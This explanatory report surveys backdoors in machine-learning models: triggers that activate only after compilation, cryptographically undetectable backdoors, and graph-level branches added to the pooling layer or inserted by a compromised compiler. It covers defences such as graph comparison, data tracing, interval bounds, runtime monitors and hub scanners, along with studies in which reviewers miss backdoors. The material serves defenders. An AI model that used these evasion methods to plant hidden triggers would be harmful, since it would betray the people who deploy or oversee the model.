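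The researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers. Before compilation, Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP gave the altered networks scores similar to clean ones. With PyTorch's compiler on a CPU, the trigger worked no better than chance before compilation but worked on 96.6% to 100% of images afterwards. At least 99.95% of predictions on clean images stayed the same, so comparing accuracy before and after compilation would not have exposed the change.

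A defender should therefore test the compiled version that will run. In one experiment, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of images with the compiler and hardware it was designed for, but only at chance level with five other combinations of compiler and hardware. Testing the compiled version can be difficult because it often lacks the functions needed to calculate gradients. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD need gradients for their searches, so they could not search such a version directly, but STRIP and SCALE-UP need only its outputs.

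Compilation can also change predictions without an attacker. Among 100 popular models on Hugging Face, the researchers found 31 for which they could construct an input pattern that consistently changed the label after compilation. They started from inputs whose two highest class scores were almost equal, so a tiny rounding difference could change the label. A planted backdoor is much more dangerous because it also works on ordinary images.

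### What undetectable means

In all these experiments, particular detectors missed a backdoor that another detector might find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a backdoor could escape every practical detector, including those nobody has invented yet. The standard measure is a detector's advantage:

advantage = |P(alarm on a backdoored network) − P(alarm on a clean network)|

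A detector's advantage is the fraction of backdoored networks it flags minus the fraction of clean networks it flags. A detector that flags 70% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.6, while guessing has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm has an advantage close to zero. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The clean networks are those that a specified, honest training procedure would produce.

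The definition has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker, black-box undetectability, assumes the detector can only submit inputs and see the network's outputs. The stronger, white-box undetectability, assumes the detector has the complete description of the network, including its architecture and all its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results. Each assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for any efficient algorithm, as modern encryption does.

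| Backdoor | Networks covered | Assumption | Undetectable to a defender who sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse | Only the answers |
| Altered random cosine features | One hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points, are hard | The full network and training data |
| Altered random ReLU features | One hidden layer | Sparse PCA, described below, is hard | The full network and training data |

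The first result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored network runs a signature check alongside the original classifier and changes the answer when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient method can find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. Seeing triggered inputs made by others doesn't help a defender create a new one. But the network's description contains the check, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that inspection would easily find it.

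The other two results hide the backdoor in random numbers. These networks draw the weights of their hidden layer at random and train only the output layer. In the ReLU version, which replaces negative values with zero, the attacker changes the distribution from which each neuron's weights come:

clean: N(0, I)  backdoored: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The sparse PCA problem is to tell two distributions of weights apart without knowing the secret direction v in which they differ. Both are normal distributions centred on zero. The first has a variance of 1 in every direction, while the second has a variance of 1 + θ along v, which involves only a few of the weights.

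Suppose each neuron has 512 weights and v involves 22 of them. If θ is 0.5, a defender who knew v could measure a variance of 1.5 along it instead of 1. A defender who didn't know v would face more than 10³⁸ possible sets of 22 weights. The assumption is that no efficient method can avoid searching them when θ is small enough. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE would also fail unless they could solve the underlying problem.

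The attacker activates these backdoors by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so a defender who obtained a triggered input and its original could recover the pattern by subtracting the original. The signature version does not have this weakness.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but fine-tuning by gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning therefore cannot remove a backdoor from the rewritten network. But a defender would have reason to be suspicious if repeated training left every weight unchanged.

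### From simple networks to modern classifiers

The white-box proofs don't cover networks such as ResNet-18, in which training sets all the layers. Two papers from May 2026 tried to address this limitation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* hides a backdoor in the fully connected layers of trained image classifiers and masks it with random noise. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Across three datasets, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average detection advantage of only 0.12.

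The paper proves that distinguishing the backdoored network from a noisy copy of the original is at least as hard as sparse PCA. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that such noisy weights do not arise naturally. The first paper justifies the comparison by noting that the noisy copy makes the same predictions as the original and contains no planted trigger, so a detector that rejects it raises a false alarm. That is true, but a company that seldom receives noisy networks could reject all of them and raise few false alarms, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

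*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* builds a backdoor by amplifying a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. The paper conjectures, without proof, that this is undetectable if the defender can't train clean networks for comparison. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors in the main tests. However, some of the triggers also worked well on clean networks. In ResNet-18, one trigger made the backdoored network classify 90% of deer as horses, but it had the same effect on 64% of deer in the clean network. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94% to 89%.

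Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who uses only the labels of poisoned data cannot install a trigger rule too hard for the defender to learn, because training on the poisoned data is itself a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger equally well.

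Defenders seldom have that many examples of triggered inputs, so the result doesn't give them a ready-made detector. Kaneko tested it on language models, but the proof isn't specific to them. The proof requires that the architecture be chosen independently of the trigger, so it doesn't cover architectures with a branch built to detect the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender could try to neutralise them without knowing whether they exist. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

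They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 30 + 45. The user can pick a random number, such as 62, and ask for 30 + 62 and 45 − 62 instead. The program answers 92 and 83, and when asked for their sum, it gives 75. The user gets the right answer without ever asking for 30 + 45. If the program also makes occasional random errors, the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

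The same idea works for a model that should compute a linear function. To predict the value at a point, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through it and extrapolates. If the model returns 7 at a distance of 2 and 9 at a distance of 3, the value at the original point should be 3. The defender never uses the model's own answer at the original point, which a backdoor could have changed. But extrapolation increases errors. If the first answer were 7.1 instead of 7, the prediction would be 3.3, so an error of 0.1 would become 0.3. The full method repeats the extrapolation with other pairs of points and takes the median.

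Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions of this for labels that are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. Their methods use only the model's outputs, so they would neutralise a backdoor in an extra branch just as well as one in the weights. But the true labels must follow one of these functions or rules, and nobody has shown that labels of photographs do. The labels of two random pictures don't tell a defender the label of a third picture on the same line through pixel space.

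The 2022 paper suggested averaging the model's predictions over noisy copies of the input. This protects only against triggers that are small compared with the noise. The 2024 paper rejects this averaging as a defence against backdoors, because an attacker can make the model give the wrong answer for all the nearby inputs as well.

### Where an extra branch falls outside the proofs

The white-box proofs concern networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. An extra path from the image to the pooling layer changes the architecture, so a defender who has the published design can find it without solving a hard mathematical problem. The proofs therefore don't protect an attacker who adds such a path.

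The signature result is closer to this case because it also adds a detector alongside the ordinary network. It shows that a defender who only submits images might never find the trigger, however cleverly they search. This guarantee doesn't extend to the checkerboard, because anyone who reads that branch's code can work out what activates it. Reading the code of a signature check would reveal the branch but would not let the defender produce a working trigger.

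The signature result also doesn't cover what happens inside the network once the attacker uses the trigger. It shows that the defender can't find a triggered image, but the attacker eventually has to submit one. A monitor could then compare the pooled features before and after the branch joins them, and the proof doesn't imply that they would match.

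## Defences that inspect the architecture

A branch added to the pooling layer can leave the weights and the activations on clean images unchanged, but it must still appear in the computational graph. In an ordinary image classifier, the image goes into a convolution with trained weights, perhaps after rescaling, and later layers receive only the convolution's output. In the backdoored network, a second path carries the raw image to the last pooling layer through fixed operations. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that their backdoor needs such a path, and pointed out that a defender could reject every architecture that has one.

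That rule would miss some backdoors. The security company HiddenLayer built two for ResNet in *ShadowLogic*, an October 2024 article that shares its name with the later paper on language models. One was triggered by solid red pixels and changed the answer to a kind of fish. It appeared in the graph as several new branches from the image. The other used only the network's answer, replacing "German shepherd" with "Pomeranian", so it needed no path from the image. A defender therefore also has to check what happens to the class scores.

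### Comparing the graph with a trusted copy

If a supplier describes a network as a ResNet-18, the defender can export the graph of a ResNet-18 from an official library and list the differences. For a backdoored pooling layer, the list would look roughly like this:

| Operation | Input | Trained weights | Trusted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | Image | Yes | Same |
| Average pooling | Last feature maps | No | Same |
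| Calculations on pixels | Image | No | Absent |
| Addition | Pooled features and result of the pixel calculations | No | Absent |
| Classification layer | Result of the addition | Yes | Takes the pooled features directly |

The comparison needs no images and works regardless of what the trigger looks like or whether the branch has useful gradients. Childress and colleagues recommend keeping the original specification of every architecture as a reference. They add that the method can miss malicious logic that an attacker has disguised or integrated deeply into the ordinary layers.

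Backdoor-free implementations of ResNet-18 also differ from one another, so the reference has to be the exact version the supplier started from, or the defender has to explain each difference. For a new or automatically designed architecture, there may be no trusted version to compare with.

Instead of interpreting the differences, a defender can rebuild the network by taking the whole architecture, including the pooling layer, from a trusted library and loading only the supplier's weights into it. This removes the branch. If the branch never responded to clean images, the rebuilt network should be exactly as accurate as before, because Langford and colleagues found that such a branch does not affect training. With the 2022 design, the trained weights compensate for the branch's slight response to ordinary images, so removing it could lower accuracy a little, though some fine-tuning should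 restore the loss. Rebuilding does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

Many users instead run whatever architecture the supplier provides. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The platform's software runs a supplier's own architecture code if the user switches on one option. Popular models from Microsoft and Salesforce require that option, so users have little reason to find it suspicious.

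### Tracing the raw image

A defender without a trusted copy can trace how data moves through the network. A trigger detector has to work on the raw image, the final class scores or the output of frozen layers. Only a few parts of a typical network handle these data, so Langford and colleagues advise tracing each of the three through the graph and checking that nothing alters it before it reaches the next trained layer.

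In the table above, one path from the image ends at a convolution, as it should, but the other reaches the addition without passing through any trained layer. If the owner plans to retrain only the classification layers, the convolutions count as frozen, so the defender also has to trace the pooled features.

Langford and colleagues also suggest banning long chains of fixed operations, because a precise trigger detector needs several in a row. Banning particular combinations would not work, because a random search using only four standard operations found 1,067 exact ways to build the same logic gate.

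### Bounding each component's output

Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values that each operation can output, given the range of its inputs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest using it to look for components whose output always has the same bounds. The two lines below assume that pixels lie between 0 and 1. The first describes a trained filter that covers two pixels, and the second describes the smooth detector from the earlier example, where s is the checkerboard's contrast.

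2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2; after retraining, 0.5x₁ + 3x₂ lies between 0 and 3.5

40s⁶ lies between 0 and 40; after retraining, it still lies between 0 and 40

The filter's bounds change with its weights, but the detector has no weights, so its bounds are fixed. Many harmless operations also have fixed bounds, such as softmax, which always gives values between 0 and 1. The method therefore produces a list of components to examine. A component that can add 40 to a feature that normally stays below 2 would be near the top.

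The calculated range can be much wider than the real one. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although the true value is always zero. Such errors build up over many layers, so the bounds are most useful for short branches.

Bounds also don't reveal which image would activate the branch. Childress and colleagues describe formal verification tools that try to prove the branch stays inactive for every image very close to a given clean one. If the proof fails, the tool can return an image that activates the branch. A proof that covers only tiny changes to each pixel would miss a checkerboard, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. These tools also become very slow on large networks.

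### Why the source code is not enough

A defender who reads only the source code can miss a branch that someone added later. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler inserts the trigger detector while translating the network, so the source stays clean. HiddenLayer's researchers directly edited the exported file, which was in ONNX, a common format that stores a network as a graph of standard operations. The 2025 paper *ShadowLogic* stresses that the weakness is in this file, not in ONNX Runtime, the program that runs it, so updating the program would leave the backdoor in place.

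Further conversion doesn't remove the branch either. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, tested this on a small classifier that detects people in camera images. The backdoor made the classifier miss a person whenever a red square appeared in the corner, and it still worked after conversion to ONNX and then to TensorRT, a format for NVIDIA chips. They also fine-tuned the network on clean data and compared it with one that had a weight backdoor.

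| Backdoor | Trigger success before fine-tuning | Trigger success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the graph | 100% | 100% | 77.4% |
| In the weights | 73.8% | 35.7% | 77.3% |

The trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer on 36.2% of images even in a network with no backdoor, so fine-tuning seems to have removed the weight backdoor completely. Ring and Divyanshu work for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner that they say detects the graph backdoor.

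The defender's way of viewing the network also affects what they can see. Langford and colleagues found that PyTorch's summary of a model's components did not show the fixed logic of their backdoor, and that one popular drawing tool shows only components with trained parameters. In another of their examples, the source code used identical-looking letters from different alphabets, so several variables appeared to be one. This disguise should fail in the full graph, which shows connections instead of names.

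Langford and colleagues advise checking the graph after the compiler has finished optimising it. Optimisation merges and reorders operations, so it makes sense to compile the trusted copy with the same settings before comparing the two. A compromised compiler may add the same branch to both versions, but compiling the trusted copy with an independent tool would reduce that risk. The source still needs checking, because a backdoor there will return each time the owner retrains and exports the network.

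### Harmless designs that look suspicious

Some ordinary networks contain the structures that these checks look for. Langford and colleagues cite YOLOv5, an object detector whose graph includes a section that looks much like a backdoor. Mish, a common activation function, chains several fixed operations together, so a ban on such chains would need an exception for it. Some published classifiers rescale the colours using hard-coded numbers before the first convolution, so fixed operations act directly on the raw image.

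ResNet's skip connections, which carry activations past some layers, are easier to dismiss. They start after the first trained convolution, so tracing the raw image would not flag them. The hardest cases are networks designed by automated search. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that these are already so irregular that an added branch would be difficult to see.

### Trainable layers around the model

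A defender who cannot rule out a branch could try to stop the trigger from reaching it intact. Langford and colleagues place a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. The first replaces each pixel's colours with weighted sums of those colours, and the second does the same with the class scores. Training sets these weights, so the attacker no longer knows what the trigger will look like when it reaches the detector.

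Langford and colleagues report that this disrupted their backdoors while preserving accuracy, but they give no figures. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the effect as partial and mention a minor loss in performance.

The earlier example suggests why the effect might be partial. Suppose the first layer turns white pixels into 0.8 and black ones into 0.1, which reduces the checkerboard's contrast from 1 to 0.7. The step detector needs a contrast of 0.95, so it outputs zero. The smooth detector still outputs 40 × 0.7⁶ = 4.7, or about 16 standard deviations of the pooled feature. Because the layer processes each pixel separately, the checkerboard keeps its shape. Training on clean images also does not specifically favour distorting the trigger, and if the layer passes the colours through almost unchanged, the backdoor will keep working.

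The layer after the network mainly protects against targeted backdoors. If a branch adds 40 to one class score, this layer spreads the addition over several classes, so the attacker can't be sure which one will score highest, though the answer may still be wrong. If the branch instead sets all the scores to zero, the layer outputs only its own constants, and every image with the trigger gets the same label.

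### Checking that users' data stay separate

Küchler and colleagues built a tool that checks for a different kind of backdoor, one that leaks data between users whose images a server processes in the same batch. The tool analyses an ONNX graph to prove that each user's output depends only on that user's own input.

The tool gives each user a number. For each value in the network, it tracks only the lowest and highest numbers among the users who could have influenced that value, because it doesn't need the complete list. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the lower minimum and the higher maximum. If the minimum and maximum differ, data from at least two users have mixed, and no later calculation can make them equal again.

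| Value | Calculated from | Lowest user | Highest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled feature for user 1 | User 1's image and the weights | 1 | 1 |
| The same feature plus a trigger detector's output | User 1's image, used twice, and the weights | 1 | 1 |
| A maximum over the whole batch | Images from users 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 |

The proof does not rule out the backdoors discussed in this report, as the second row shows. A branch that reads one user's image and changes that user's answer never mixes data between users, so the tool would certify the network as safe for batching.

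Küchler and colleagues applied the tool to 1,680 model files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks between users, found leaks in 269 and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The tool can analyse a network only if the network processes inputs in batches, all its internal arrays have fixed sizes, and the tool has a rule for each operation in the network. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to analyse. Each proof holds only for the input size tested, so an operator who accepts several sizes has to check each one.

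The 269 leaks were accidental and came from an operation that rounds activations to 8 bits using the lowest and highest values in the whole batch. If one user's activations lie between 0 and 2.55, the 256 levels are 0.01 apart and a value of 1.23 stays the same. If another user's image in the same batch produces an activation of 25.5, the levels are 0.1 apart and the first user's 1.23 becomes 1.2, which slightly changes the first user's result. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit.

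A similar method might help find trigger detectors. Instead of user numbers, the labels could record whether a value came from the raw image through fixed operations alone, and the tool could flag any such value that reached a late layer. This would automate the tracing that Langford and colleagues recommend, but Küchler and colleagues did not test it.

### How well reviewers find backdoors

Two small studies suggest that people reading the code usually miss these backdoors. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 students, including five doctoral candidates in fields related to machine learning. In the first part, participants spent a minute on each pair of architectures and chose the one they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored one 33% of the time, mostly for reasons such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

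In the second part, participants knew that the code might contain a backdoor and had two minutes for each design. They found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored designs, or 37%, and lacked confidence in about half of those answers. They found it in eight of 11 reviews of two designs, but in only three of 19 reviews of the other four. Participants also suspected something in 10 of 25 reviews of clean designs. The most common false alarm was over standard code for downloading trained weights. Langford and colleagues describe the results as anecdotal because the sample was small.

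In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues published a similar study of models that process both images and text. Their backdoor changes the activations of an intermediate layer when a certain word or character appears in the text. Fourteen participants, including ten doctoral students and three people from industry, received clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models. The backdoor changed 1% to 1.5% of each file.

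During the first 15 minutes, participants did not know about the backdoors, and nobody raised a security concern. Most preferred the backdoored version, by 8 to 6 for one model and 10 to 4 for the other. After a warning and another five minutes, one participant found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other.

The participants did not have to search a whole repository for the right file, which made the task easier than a real review. They also had the clean version of each file, so an automated comparison could have narrowed the search to the lines that differed. The study is therefore stronger evidence against unaided reading than against code inspection in general.

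On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues also tested whether two chatbots could recognise the backdoors in the six designs from their study. GPT-3.5 recognised none of them, though it noticed one of the lookalike letters and took it for a possible typing error. Google's Bard identified about half when asked a simple question, but it also flagged harmless components. Both models are now obsolete, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could find. Ring and Divyanshu showed that by August 2025 ChatGPT could write a working backdoor into a small classifier, which suggests that newer models may also be better at recognising one.

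Because reviewers did so poorly, Briglia and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the model as it runs. It measures how similar the activations in each layer are to those in the next, learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that depart from it. In one model, it detected all 500 inputs with the trigger and raised false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. In the other, it detected 92.4%, with false alarms on 9.9%. The monitor can also help identify the trigger, because removing the word that contributed most to an alarm usually stopped it. An attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change over several layers.

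### Suspicious files on public model hubs

Commercial scanners already look for extra branches in public models. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, an "architectural backdoor" warning typically refers to a parallel path from a model's input to its output. JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* describes a broader category that includes hidden layers, conditional paths and structures that bypass important calculations. Both descriptions concern the graph's structure, so a warning doesn't necessarily mean anyone has found a trigger.

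The largest published figures cover far more than backdoors. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that, up to 1 April 2025, 51,700 models on Hugging Face, out of 1.41 million repositories, had 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues. The issues include files that can run harmful code when opened. Protect AI does not say how many were architectural backdoors, although the survey by Childress and colleagues presents the total as evidence of them.

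Individual warnings are also hard to interpret. Palo Alto Networks' entry *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* lists a file that the scanner marked "Suspicious" in October 2024, and its entry *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* gives the same result for an NVIDIA model scanned on 27 July 2026. Neither entry describes a trigger or shows that the model misbehaves.

At least one warning has a plausible innocent explanation. In *security warning on model.onnx*, the Hugging Face user hugging-joe asked the developer Minish Lab about a warning on one of its models. Minish Lab replied that it believed the warning was a false positive, probably caused by the model's unusual way of processing its input, and pointed to the public code that had produced the file.

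Childress and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that no public analysis had shown that the suspicious branches in flagged files could be triggered, though elsewhere in the survey they call some of them confirmed. To confirm a backdoor, an analyst would need to find an input that activates the branch, then show that the model's answer changes and that removing the branch restores the original answer. If the branch uses a simple fixed detector, the analyst may be able to work out from its operations what that input has to look like.
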